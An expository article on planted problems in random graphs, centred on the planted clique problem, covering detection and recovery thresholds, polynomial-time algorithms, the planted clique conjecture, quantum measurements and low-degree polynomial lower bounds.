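# Planted problems and statistical-computational gaps

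## What it means to plant a solution

A planted problem is a random instance of a computational problem in which someone has hidden a solution. The solution might be a group of mutual friends in an otherwise random network, or an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause of a random logical formula. Statisticians use planted problems as simplified models of finding a signal in noise, and computer scientists use them to study which random problems are hard. In many of these models, the data determine the solution, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds it. The difference between what the data determine and what fast algorithms can find is called a statistical-computational gap.

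### Two ways to make an instance

Suppose someone flips a coin for each of the 45 pairs among ten people, and heads means the two know each other. The result is a random graph with ten vertices, where an edge joins each pair of acquaintances. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. After flipping the coins, that person doesn't know whether the graph contains a clique of five. There are 252 sets of five vertices, and each forms a clique with probability 1/1024, because all ten of its pairs have to come up heads. The average number of 5-cliques is therefore 252/1024, or about 0.25, so at least three in four such graphs contain none.

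The other way is to start from the answer. The maker picks five vertices, joins all ten pairs among them, and then flips a coin for each of the other 35 pairs. The maker then knows a solution without having searched for one, and anyone can check it by looking up ten pairs. Someone who gets only the graph has 252 candidate sets to search. A computer can do that instantly, but the number of candidate sets grows much faster than the number of pairs to check. With 1,000 vertices and a clique of 20, checking a solution means looking up 190 pairs, while there are about 3 × 10^41 candidate sets.

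The two recipes define two probability distributions over graphs. A graph from the null distribution is purely random, with nothing hidden in it. For a graph from the planted distribution, the maker first chooses a hidden solution and then generates the data around it. The solver knows both recipes, including the size of the clique, but not the outcomes of the random choices. The clique's position must be one of those choices because, as Wein (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it would succeed if the position were fixed.

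Planting also changes how likely each graph is. A graph with three 5-cliques can arise by planting in three ways, so the planted distribution makes it three times as likely as a graph with one. For any graph, the planted probability divided by the null probability (the likelihood ratio) equals its number of 5-cliques divided by the average number under the null, 0.25. Every 5-clique in the graph is also equally likely to be the planted one, so even a solver with unlimited time can do no better than list them all and guess. With only ten vertices, the guess will often be wrong, because a planted graph of this size contains on average about 2.6 other 5-cliques. Most of these replace one member of the planted clique with an outside vertex that is adjacent to the other four.

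### Detection, recovery and refutation

Detection means deciding whether an instance came from the planted or the null distribution. A test can miss a planted instance or raise a false alarm on a null one. The smallest possible sum of these two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

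In the toy case, the best test answers "planted" exactly when the graph contains a 5-clique. It correctly identifies every planted graph and raises a false alarm on at most a quarter of null graphs, so the total variation distance is at least 0.75. Another test takes less computation because it counts edges instead of searching for a clique. Null graphs have 22.5 edges on average and planted graphs have 27.5, so the test answers "planted" at 26 or more. It does worse overall, erring on about 19% of null graphs and 25% of planted ones.

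In *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, Wu and Xu (2018) say that a test achieves detection if the sum of its two error rates tends to 0 as the instance size n grows. It achieves weak detection if the sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, which means the test does somewhat better than a coin flip.

Recovery means finding the hidden solution in an instance from the planted distribution, and it can be exact, almost exact, or correlated. Exact recovery identifies every vertex correctly with probability tending to 1. Almost exact recovery allows errors on a vanishing fraction of the hidden set. Correlated recovery only requires doing better than random guessing. The distinction matters when interpreting a theorem, because correlated recovery can be possible at signal levels where exact recovery is impossible.

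Refutation means giving a proof, correct for every input, that an instance has no solution of the stated quality. In Wein's formulation, a refuter outputs NO or MAYBE. It must output MAYBE on every graph that contains a clique of the given size and NO on almost all null graphs. The first condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. For example, a refuter for 5-cliques can safely output NO when fewer than five vertices have at least four neighbours, because every member of a 5-clique has at least four. But a random graph on ten vertices has seven or eight such vertices on average, so this refuter almost always outputs MAYBE.

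An algorithm for one of these tasks can sometimes solve another. To turn an exact recovery algorithm into a detection test, we run it and answer "planted" if its output is a clique of the right size. A refuter also gives a detection test if we read NO as "null" and MAYBE as "planted". Both methods require that, with high probability (tending to 1), a null instance does not contain the hidden structure, and the first also requires a solution that can be checked. In general, there is no comparable link between recovery and refutation. If a recovery algorithm finds no solution, that does not prove that none exists, because the algorithm's guarantee covers only typical planted inputs.

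Detection can also be strictly easier than recovery. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) studies the planted dense subgraph problem, where the maker hides a set of vertices with more edges among them than elsewhere, instead of a full clique. In some regimes the solver can detect the planting from the total edge count alone, which is also partly possible in the toy case, but the count gives very little information about where the dense part is.

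Recovery and refutation can also differ in difficulty, so calling a planted problem hard is incomplete without naming the task. Wein gives the example of colouring a graph in which each vertex has d neighbours, using k colours, where k is a large constant, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Fast algorithms partly recover a planted colouring once d exceeds k², whereas refutation becomes easy only beyond 4k².

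### Running times and the two thresholds

An algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most n^c steps for some fixed c. An exponential-time algorithm takes something like 2^n steps. Quasi-polynomial time lies in between, with an exponent that grows slowly with n, as in n^(log n). For n = 1,000, a machine that performs a billion steps per second finishes n² steps in a millisecond, but needs about 25 trillion years for n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2. It would need far longer for 2^n steps, a number with 302 digits.

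Statements about growth usually ignore constant factors. O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and Θ(f) means both. o(f) means negligible compared with f as n grows. "Easy" in this literature therefore means only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, which might still be far too slow to run.

Every planted model has a parameter that sets the strength of its signal, such as the size of the clique or the number of samples. The statistical threshold is the signal level above which a task is possible with unlimited computing time. The computational threshold is the level above which a polynomial-time algorithm is known or believed to succeed. If the computational threshold is higher, the range between the two is the statistical-computational gap, where the task is possible but apparently hard. For cliques, the statistical threshold is about 2 log₂ n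 vertices, while the best known polynomial-time algorithms need a clique of order √n.

Some planted models have no gap. Suppose the maker splits n vertices into two equal communities and joins each pair with probability a/n inside a community and b/n across communities. According to Wu and Xu, detection and correlated recovery are both possible when (a − b)² > 2(a + b) and impossible when the inequality is reversed. If a = 5 and b = 1, each vertex has on average 2.5 neighbours in its own community and 0.5 in the other, and both tasks are possible (16 > 12). If a falls to 4, both are impossible (9 < 10), even with unlimited computation. Fast algorithms that use the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from walks on the graph work all the way down to the statistical threshold.

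The evidence for the different regions of such a picture is uneven. Researchers show that a region is easy by giving an algorithm and proving that it works, and they use classical statistics to show that a region is impossible. But the claim that the region in between is hard covers every possible algorithm.

### Why NP-hardness does not settle the matter

The standard theory of hard problems in computer science starts from two classes, P and NP. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Finding large cliques is a standard example. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching all of Facebook for 300 users who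 are all friends with each other. He notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

But NP-hardness is about the worst case. It means that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm succeeds on every graph. Planted problems belong to average-case complexity, where an algorithm need only succeed on most inputs from one distribution. The reductions that prove clique NP-hard turn logical formulas into graphs with a rigid layout that coin flips essentially never produce. An algorithm could fail on all of these graphs and still find nearly every planted clique. Fast algorithms do find planted cliques that are large enough. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) also observes that current tools often solve or closely approximate real instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP).

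A proof that no fast algorithm can find planted cliques would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether a graph contains a k-clique that includes a given set of vertices, and a solver could use it to build a clique one vertex at a time. When the planted clique is the only one of its size, this procedure finds it. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that planted instances are hard, because the hard instances could be so rare that random sampling almost never produces them. Wein writes that the tools do not currently exist to prove these problems hard, even assuming P ≠ NP.

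P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, though AI systems had settled several related questions in the previous few months. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports two of these results. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability of formulas with three variables per clause requires exponential time in the worst case. Both companies then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raised it to 96% after the second.

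Neither result is about random instances. Most gap conjectures also rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so a faster but still super-polynomial algorithm for satisfiability does not contradict them. But the first result shows that a hardness conjecture can go unrefuted for a long time and still be false.

So researchers start from conjectures and try to test them and connect them through reductions, which are fast, randomised procedures that turn instances of one planted problem into instances of another. The reductions behind NP-hardness only have to preserve the answer. A reduction between planted problems must also map the planted distribution of the first problem to that of the second, and the null distribution to the null distribution, at least up to a small total variation distance. If the output is within distance ε of the right distribution, any test for the second problem errs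 on it with probability at most ε more than usual, so a fast test for the second problem yields one for the first. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) traces the method to a 2013 result that derived the gap in a natural statistics problem from the conjectured hardness of planted clique. Many reductions from planted clique have followed, but they would no longer be evidence of hardness if someone found a fast algorithm for planted clique below √n.

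The tests are lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, such as those that compute a low-degree polynomial in the data. Each is a proof that every algorithm in the class fails below some signal level. The proof needs no unproved assumption, and the class can include most of the techniques people use. But the bound may not hold for all polynomial-time algorithms, because for certain planted problems a fast method outside the class does better.

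## Finding a clique hidden in a random graph

The ten-vertex example was a small case of the planted clique problem, one of the most studied planted problems. The general problem has n vertices and a planted clique of k vertices. In standard notation, G(n, 1/2) is the null distribution, in which each edge appears with probability 1/2, and G(n, 1/2, k) is the planted distribution. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, credit Jerrum and Kučera with introducing the recovery problem and Saks with the detection version, all in the 1990s. In a common variant, each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, so k is the average clique size.

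### How large the clique has to be

A planted clique stands out only if it is larger than the cliques that arise by chance. A null graph has C(n, k) sets of k vertices, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and each set forms a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). The average number of k-cliques is therefore

C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2) ≤ n^k · 2^(−k(k−1)/2) = 2^(k(log₂ n − (k−1)/2)).

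The last exponent turns negative once k − 1 exceeds 2 log₂ n. *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) uses this bound to show that if k > (2 + ε) log₂ n for some fixed ε > 0, a null graph has no k-clique with high probability. A solver with unlimited time can then detect the planting by searching for a k-clique. With high probability, the planted clique is also the largest clique in a planted graph, so exact recovery has the same threshold.

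For smaller cliques, with k < (2 − ε) log₂ n, a null graph contains a great many k-cliques, and their number varies little relative to its average. The likelihood ratio, which is the number of k-cliques in the graph divided by the average number under the null, is then close to 1 on almost every graph. Mao proves that its variance under the null tends to 0. The error rates of any test add up to at least 1 minus half the square root of that variance, so no test can do noticeably better than guessing, and the statistical threshold is 2 log₂ n.

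For n = 10,000, 2 log₂ n is about 27. By the exact formula, the average number of 21-cliques is about 12 and the average number of 22-cliques is about 0.0025. The largest natural clique therefore has 21 vertices in nearly every graph of this size, so a planted clique of 22 already stands out. The asymptotic formula, 2 log₂ n, is too high because it replaces C(n, k) with n^k, and the error shrinks only slowly relative to log n. Recovery is slightly less reliable than detection at k = 22, because about one planted graph in twenty has an outside vertex adjacent to 21 of the 22 members, which creates a second 22-clique, as in the ten-vertex example. At k = 27 this happens in about one graph in 500.

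One way to find the clique is to try every set of about 2 log₂ n vertices as a seed. If the seed is a clique, the method collects all the vertices adjacent to every member of it. When the seed lies inside the planted clique, a vertex outside that clique is adjacent to the whole seed with probability only about 1/n², so the seed grows into exactly the planted clique. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, give the running time of such an enumeration as n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. For n = 10,000 there are about 9 × 10^79 seeds of 27 vertices. Building seeds one vertex at a time and dropping any that stop being cliques would reduce the work, but a random graph of this size still contains about 2 × 10^20 cliques, and listing them at a billion per second would take around 7,000 years.

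### Polynomial-time algorithms

Much faster algorithms exist for much larger cliques. Kunisky and Mao (2026) list the main ones, with their clique sizes and running times, in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*.

The simplest method, which Kučera described in 1995, outputs the k vertices with the most neighbours. A typical vertex has about n/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A clique member has about k/2 more, because half of its pairs within the clique would otherwise have no edge. For n = 10,000 the standard deviation is 50. A clique of 100 gives each member about 50 extra neighbours, but the highest count among 10,000 ordinary vertices is nearly 200 above average. The clique needs roughly 700 vertices for every member to rank above every outsider. In general, the largest chance deviation among n vertices is of order √(n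 log n), so the method needs a clique of that order. It runs in O(n²) time, about as long as it takes to read the graph.

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm in 1998 by using the eigenvectors of the graph's matrix. Their method can be explained with a matrix that has +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge. For a random graph with no planted clique, the eigenvalues of this matrix lie roughly between −2√n and 2√n. A planted clique of k vertices contributes a block of ones, which on its own has eigenvalue k and an eigenvector that is nonzero only on the clique's vertices. When k exceeds √n, the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix rises above 2√n, which is enough to detect the clique. As k grows further, the corresponding eigenvector aligns more closely with the clique.

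Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used a matrix of zeros and ones, whose first eigenvector mostly reflects the overall density of edges and whose second reveals the clique. Their algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest entries in the second eigenvector and outputs all vertices adjacent to at least three quarters of them. They proved that it recovers the clique in O(n³) time when k ≥ 10√n. For n = 10,000 that means 1,000 vertices, which is more than the degree method needs. The required clique size grows more slowly with n than it does for the degree method, but with the proven constants it is smaller only for larger graphs. The largest eigenvalue can be used to detect that a clique is present once it has about √n = 100 vertices.

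The same 1998 paper also showed how to find a clique of size c√n for any fixed c > 0. The algorithm picks a seed of s vertices and keeps only their common neighbours. If the whole seed lies in the clique, about n/2^s vertices remain, including all the other clique members. The clique is almost as large as before, but the square root of the number of vertices has fallen by a factor of 2^(s/2), so the remaining problem is easier. Trying every seed multiplies the running time by n^s. But a random seed falls inside a clique of order √n with probability of order n^(−s/2), so about n^(s/2) random seeds are enough, as Kunisky and Mao point out. Each extra seed vertex therefore lowers the required clique size by a factor of √2 and multiplies the running time by another factor of √n.

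With boosting, the algorithm can find a hidden clique of c√n vertices in polynomial time for any constant c > 0. The exponent in the running time grows without limit as c shrinks, so the method takes more than polynomial time on a clique of, say, √n/log n vertices.

Among the older methods, Deshpande and Montanari's 2015 message-passing algorithm is the best base for boosting. For each ordered pair of vertices (i, j), it stores a score for how likely i is to be in the clique, ignoring whether i and j share an edge. Each round recomputes all the scores from the previous ones. An edge from i to a likely member raises i's score, and a missing edge lowers it. Leaving out j stops evidence from j from going straight back to j. If k exceeds √(n/e), or about 0.61√n, the members' scores rise clearly above the rest after enough rounds. Below that size, the scores stop changing before they separate.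 The algorithm runs in O(n² log n) time. For n = 10,000, its threshold is about 61 vertices.

At n = 10,000, a clique is detectable in principle from 22 vertices, while message passing needs 61. Boosting with two seed vertices lowers 61 to about 30. It takes about 110,000 random pairs to find one inside a clique of 30, and each pair leaves a graph of about 2,500 vertices to process, which a computer can easily handle. (These figures come from asymptotic formulas, which are only a rough guide for graphs this small.) At n = 10^12, the two thresholds are about 80 and 607,000, and closing the gap would take 26 seed vertices and a running time of around n^15. The gap is small at first and widens as n grows, so an instance that is hard in practice needs a large graph.

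### Trading time for clique size

For each exponent τ, Kunisky and Mao looked for the smallest λ such that an algorithm can find a clique of size k = λ√n in time n^τ. The table gives some of their results for randomised algorithms. The earlier exponents come from combining message passing with random seeds.

| Clique size | Vertices at n = 1,000,000, rounded up | Earlier exponent | Kunisky and Mao's exponent |
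|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6066√n | 607 | 2.0000 | 2.0000 |
| 0.4289√n | 429 | 2.5000 | 2.0428 |
| 0.3033√n | 304 | 3.0000 | 2.3712 |
| 0.2145√n | 215 | 3.5000 | 2.7947 |
| 0.1517√n | 152 | 4.0000 | 3.2501 |
| 0.0759√n | 76 | 5.0000 | 4.1989 |

The method uses a signed count of small trees. For each placement of a tree with v vertices on v vertices of the graph, it multiplies +1 for each tree edge present in the graph and −1 for each one missing. In a null graph this product averages 0. In a planted graph it also averages 0, unless all v vertices lie in the clique, in which case it is always 1. When the products are summed over all placements, the clique contributes about k^v, while the random fluctuations are of order n^(v/2). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about λ^v, which shrinks as the tree gets larger if λ < 1.

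Summing over many different trees fixes this, because their signals add up while their fluctuations are uncorrelated and partly cancel. Cayley's formula gives v^(v−2) trees on v labelled vertices, and this number divided by v! grows roughly like e^v. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of the sum over all trees is then about (eλ²)^v, which grows with v exactly when λ > 1/√e, the same threshold as for message passing. Kunisky and Mao describe it as folklore that message passing, written out over all its rounds, amounts to counting signed trees.

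The trees have to grow with n, if only slowly, and checking all n^v placements would take more than polynomial time. Colour-coding, a technique from 1995, avoids this. The algorithm gives each vertex of the graph one of v colours at random and counts only the placements in which all the colours differ. It builds these placements from smaller pieces, storing, for every vertex and every set of colours, the signed total of all partial trees that hang from that vertex and use exactly those colours. Two pieces with no colours in common share no vertices, so the algorithm can join them without recording which vertices each one used. Only a fraction of about e^(−v) of placements get v different colours, and the algorithm makes up for this by averaging over many colourings. Because v is much smaller than log n, the overhead grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

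Any larger family of connected templates would lower the threshold further, provided an algorithm can still count it. Kunisky and Mao use graphs of bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree (trees have treewidth 1). The number of connected graphs with treewidth at most 2, divided by v!, grows like 9.07^v, which gives a threshold of 1/√9.07, or about 0.332. Counting them directly takes about n³ steps, but the slow part can be done as a matrix multiplication, which reduces the time to n^ω, where ω is the exponent of the fastest method for multiplying two n × n matrices. Their other improvement uses trees and seeds again, but counts the trees for all the seeds together in one sequence of matrix products rather than separately for each seed. With two seed vertices, this also takes time n^ω and finds slightly smaller cliques, of size 0.3033√n.

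The 2.3712 in the table is an older bound on ω. Two weeks later, OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4 with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. The exponent for 0.3033√n is therefore now 2.25.

A later OpenAI preprint, from November 2026, may undercut one of Kunisky and Mao's conclusions. Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) is a real barrier for algorithms that run in nearly linear time, meaning about n² steps for an input with about n²/2 pairs. Kunisky and Mao answered no, assuming that ω = 2, as many people believed. The preprint gives a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a computer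 has checked only part of it. If the proof holds, Deshpande and Montanari's question stays open, although the 2.0428 in the table comes close to settling it.

None of these results applies to cliques of size o(√n). For small λ, Kunisky and Mao's exponent is about log₂(1/λ) + 0.98. Boosted message passing already had the same leading term, and the new algorithms lower the exponent by about 0.8.

### The planted clique conjecture

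The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find or detect a planted clique much smaller than √n. In the form that Hirahara and Shimizu treat as standard, for every constant α between 0 and 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a k-clique in G(n, 1/2, k) with probability 1/2 when k = n^(1/2−α). In the detection form, no such algorithm has an advantage of 1/3, where the advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "planted" on planted and on null graphs. Some authors conjecture hardness for every k that is negligible compared with √n, which also covers sizes such as √n/log n.

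The smallest planted clique that known polynomial-time algorithms can find has stayed at order √n since 1998. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), from July, says that all such algorithms need a clique of at least that order, and Kunisky and Mao said the same in September. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Fortnow's catalogue of the computer science part, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has no heading on planted clique. Its absence is only weak evidence of hardness, since the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Cryptographers still rely on the planted clique conjecture, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), from November, assumes a stronger form that rules out even some algorithms slower than polynomial time. Most of the positive evidence for hardness consists of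 lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, which later sections cover.

Until 2024 it was unclear whether the recovery and detection forms of the conjecture were equivalent. A recovery algorithm gives a detector, as explained earlier. In the other direction, we can use a detector to test whether a vertex v is in the clique by deleting v and all its neighbours, then running the detector on the remaining graph. If v is in the clique, the deletion removes the whole clique and leaves a purely random graph. Otherwise, about half of the clique remains. But recovering the clique this way takes n runs, one per vertex, and all of them have to be right, so a detector that errs a third of the time is not reliable enough. Earlier reductions either assumed a detector with a tiny error rate or made the clique much smaller.

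Hirahara and Shimizu resolved this difficulty by amplification. They showed how to turn an algorithm with constant success probability into one whose failure probability is exponentially small in some power of n. The proof relies partly on the fact that a random subset of the vertices of a planted graph is itself a planted instance with a proportionally smaller clique, so the algorithm can be tried on many smaller graphs taken from a single one. The clique shrinks a little relative to the square root of the graph's size, but this doesn't matter because the conjecture covers every α. The recovery and detection forms are therefore equivalent, at least when the detector has to work for every clique size from n^(1/2−α) upwards.

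The planted clique conjecture also has an equivalent form that connects it to worst-case hardness. Call a graph incompressible if no computer program much shorter than the full list of its edges and non-edges can print it. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every fast algorithm fails on some graph that has a large clique and is incompressible apart from the savings the clique allows. Without the incompressibility condition, this would be the kind of statement that follows from NP-hardness. The condition makes a substantial difference because the rigid graphs from the known NP-hardness reductions compress well. Hirahara and Shimizu call the planted clique conjecture the stronger and less widely believed assumption.

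Refutation is not known to be equivalent to these statements. A fast refuter for cliques of size n^(1/2−α) would also be a detector, so it would disprove the conjecture, but nobody has shown the converse. Hirahara and Shimizu show that a refuter that works on only a 1/n^c fraction of null graphs, for some constant c, would imply one that works on nearly all of them (possibly for a different α).

### What counting edges achieves

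The detection form allows an advantage of up to 1/3, and counting edges easily gives some advantage. The clique adds about k²/4 edges on average, while the number of edges in a null graph has a standard deviation of about n/(2√2). Guessing "planted" when more than half of all pairs are edges therefore gives an advantage of about k²/(2√π n). For n = 10,000 and k = 30, the clique adds about 218 edges, the standard deviation is about 3,535, and the advantage is 2.5 percentage points. When k is a constant multiple of √n, the advantage stays above a fixed constant.

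A 2022 paper based its results on the conjecture that no fast algorithm has an advantage above 1/n. Edge counting refutes this conjecture because it achieves a larger advantage, of order k²/n. Hirahara and Shimizu pointed this out and showed how to repair the results with a weaker assumption.

They went on to prove that edge counting is close to the best possible if the planted clique conjecture holds. In the variant where each vertex joins the clique independently, no polynomial-time test can beat k²/n by a factor of n^γ, for any constant γ > 0. When the clique has exactly k vertices, their bound is weaker, and they left open whether the advantage must be small for k between n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). For the independent variant, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, then found the exact constant. Under the conjecture, the best polynomial-time advantage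 is k²/(2√π n) up to a factor that tends to 1, so no fast test does noticeably better than counting edges. (They write the bound as k²/(√π n) because they define advantage as twice the difference in probabilities.)

When the clique is smaller than √n, a polynomial-time algorithm can detect its presence slightly better than by guessing. If the conjecture holds, though, any such algorithm finds the clique with probability smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c.

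The hint comes from a careless way of planting and can be removed. Nagda and Raghavendra construct another planted distribution, whose graphs also contain a clique of at least n^(1/2−α) vertices. If the planted clique conjecture holds, every polynomial-time test has an advantage below 1/n^D on this distribution, where D is any constant chosen in advance. They slightly reweight the usual planted graphs until simple statistics such as the edge count no longer reveal the clique, and then add a little noise. The sampling takes polynomial time, so the method can be used to hide cliques efficiently.

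### Quantum measurements

These results all concern ordinary computers. Havlicek and colleagues looked for an efficient quantum algorithm that detects a clique of size n^(1/2−ε) from a single graph, but did not find one. Their results describe how much information about the clique survives different quantum encodings and measurements.

One encoding stores the graph in O(log n) qubits by writing the edges as plus and minus signs. Any measurement needs at least on the order of n^(1+2ε) (ln n)² copies of this state to achieve a constant advantage. Another encoding uses one qubit for each pair of vertices and applies the Schur transform, an efficient operation that sorts quantum states by their symmetries. The easiest part of the output to measure depends only on the number of edges, so it is almost useless for cliques smaller than √n. A different part retains nearly all the information needed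 for detection, but nobody knows how to read it efficiently.

Detection becomes easy if the solver receives a coherent sample instead of an ordinary graph. A coherent sample is a quantum superposition of all graphs, in which the amplitude of each graph is the square root of its probability. For the null distribution, this is an equal superposition, and one layer of standard quantum gates turns it into a string of zeros. For the planted distribution, the same gates produce all zeros with a probability no greater than the chance that a null graph contains a k-clique, which is at most 0.0025 when n = 10,000 and k = 22. So a single coherent sample is enough to detect the clique in O(n²) time, down to the statistical threshold.

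This does not contradict the planted clique conjecture, because the solver there gets one ordinary graph. A fast quantum method for turning that graph into the matching coherent sample would make detection easy, so the quantum version of the conjecture implies that no such method exists. Havlicek and colleagues note that the quantum version is not known to follow from the classical one.

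## Predicting hardness with low-degree polynomials

Much of the evidence that planted cliques smaller than √n are hard to find comes from studying algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. Researchers can often work out exactly which parameter values make these polynomials fail, and for many planted problems the best known fast algorithms fail at the same values. The method grew out of pseudo-calibration, a technique for proving limits on the sum-of-squares hierarchy, which a later section covers.

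### Why a polynomial can stand in for an algorithm

We can write a graph as a list of numbers, one for each pair of vertices, with 1 for an edge and 0 for a missing edge. The number of edges is the sum of the list, which is a polynomial of degree 1. To count triangles, we multiply the three numbers for each triple of vertices and add up the products, which gives a polynomial of degree 3. The number of copies of any pattern with d edges is a polynomial of degree d. Kunisky and Mao's signed counts of trees with v vertices are also polynomials, of degree v − 1.

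Polynomials can often approximate methods based on eigenvalues. Suppose an n × n matrix built from the data has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1 under the null distribution, but has one eigenvalue of 1.1 under the planted distribution. Wein suggests raising every eigenvalue to a high even power and summing the results. The sum is at most n under the null. Under the planted distribution it is at least 1.1 to that power, which exceeds n = 10,000 once the power reaches 98. The sum is a polynomial in the matrix entries because it equals the trace of the matrix raised to the same power. The power needed grows in proportion to log n, while message passing with a constant number of rounds usually needs only constant degree. "Low degree" therefore normally means degree of order log n, or slightly more.

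A polynomial of constant degree has only polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it quickly if the coefficients are easy to compute. At degree log n, adding up the terms one by one takes quasi-polynomial time, although techniques such as colour-coding speed up some cases. The class may therefore include tests that are too slow to run, but this doesn't weaken a lower bound. A lower bound can mislead, though, if the class leaves out a useful fast algorithm. For example, the determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, but a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. Researchers who use the low-degree method to predict hardness assume that such high-degree polynomials don't help with natural statistical problems.

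### Separation and the low-degree advantage

A polynomial strongly separates the planted distribution from the null if its averages under the two distributions differ by much more than its standard deviation under either one. A cutoff halfway between the averages then gives a test whose error rates tend to 0. Weak separation only requires the difference to be at least a constant fraction of the larger standard deviation.

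The low-degree advantage is an upper limit on how well a polynomial can separate. Write E_P and E_Q for averages under the planted and null distributions, and SD_Q for the standard deviation under the null. Then

Adv(D) = the maximum of (E_P f − E_Q f) / SD_Q(f) over polynomials f of degree at most D.

Ignoring the standard deviation under the planted distribution can only make this ratio larger. So if Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the distributions, and if it tends to 0, none weakly separates them. Many papers, including *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (2026), define the advantage so that its square is larger by 1, so their condition for ruling out weak separation is that the advantage tends to 1.

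The advantage has an exact formula in terms of the likelihood ratio L, which is a graph's probability under the planted distribution divided by its probability under the null. The average of f under the planted distribution equals the average of L·f under the null.

To derive the formula, we write +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge. For each set α of vertex pairs, let χ_α be the product of the numbers for those pairs, with χ = 1 for the empty set. Under the null, χ_α averages 0 for every nonempty α. When we multiply χ_α by χ_β, the pairs in both sets cancel because (±1)² = 1, so the product averages 0 unless α = β, when it is always 1. The χ_α therefore behave like perpendicular axes of unit length.

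Every polynomial of degree at most D is a sum of terms c_α χ_α, where α contains at most D pairs. Let m_α = E_P χ_α. Leaving out the empty set, which affects neither quantity, we get

SD_Q(f)² = Σ c_α² and E_P f − E_Q f = Σ c_α m_α.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when the coefficients c_α are proportional to m_α, so

Adv(D)² = Σ m_α², summed over all α with between 1 and D pairs.

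The number m_α is also E_Q[L·χ_α], the coordinate of L along the axis χ_α. Dropping all coordinates of L with more than D pairs gives the truncated likelihood ratio L^(≤D). The best polynomial is L^(≤D) − 1, and the advantage is its norm, √(E_Q[(L^(≤D) − 1)²]). With no limit on the degree, the squared advantage is the variance of L, which gave the statistical threshold of 2 log₂ n in the previous section.

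### The calculation for planted clique

In planted clique, for a fixed clique, χ_α averages 1 if all v of its vertices lie in the clique and 0 otherwise, like the signed trees in the previous section. So m_α is the probability that the clique contains all v vertices. This probability is at most (k/n)^v, so the pattern adds at most (k/n)^(2v) to the squared advantage.

Each of the roughly n²/2 single edges contributes about (k/n)⁴, for a total of k⁴/(2n²). With n = 10,000, this is 0.03 for k = 50 and 8 for k = 200. The square root of this total, about 0.18 for k = 50 and 2.8 for k = 200, is the number of standard deviations by which the clique raises the edge count. Triangles contribute k⁶/(6n³), or about 0.003 and 11 for the same two values of k. In general, the copies of one shape with v vertices contribute at most (k²/n)^v, so larger shapes matter less when k is below √n and can matter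 more when it is above.

The number of shapes also grows, and it grows fast: v vertices allow 2^(v(v−1)/2) edge patterns. The limit on the degree keeps this under control, as Cheng Mao shows in his tutorial. When v is at most 2√D, there are at most 2^(v√D) patterns on a given set of v vertices, so all patterns with v vertices together contribute at most

(2^(√D) · k²/n)^v.

If k ≤ n^(1/2−ε), then k²/n is at most n^(−2ε). As long as √D is much smaller than log n, the factor 2^(√D) grows more slowly than any power of n, so it can't offset this. Patterns with more than 2√D vertices have few edges per vertex, and Mao bounds their number by counting the ways to choose the edges. That step needs √D to be much smaller than log n/log log n. The sum then tends to 0, so for these k no polynomial of degree o((log n/log log n)²) separates the distributions even weakly. When k is much larger than √n,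 the edge count, which has degree 1, separates them strongly.

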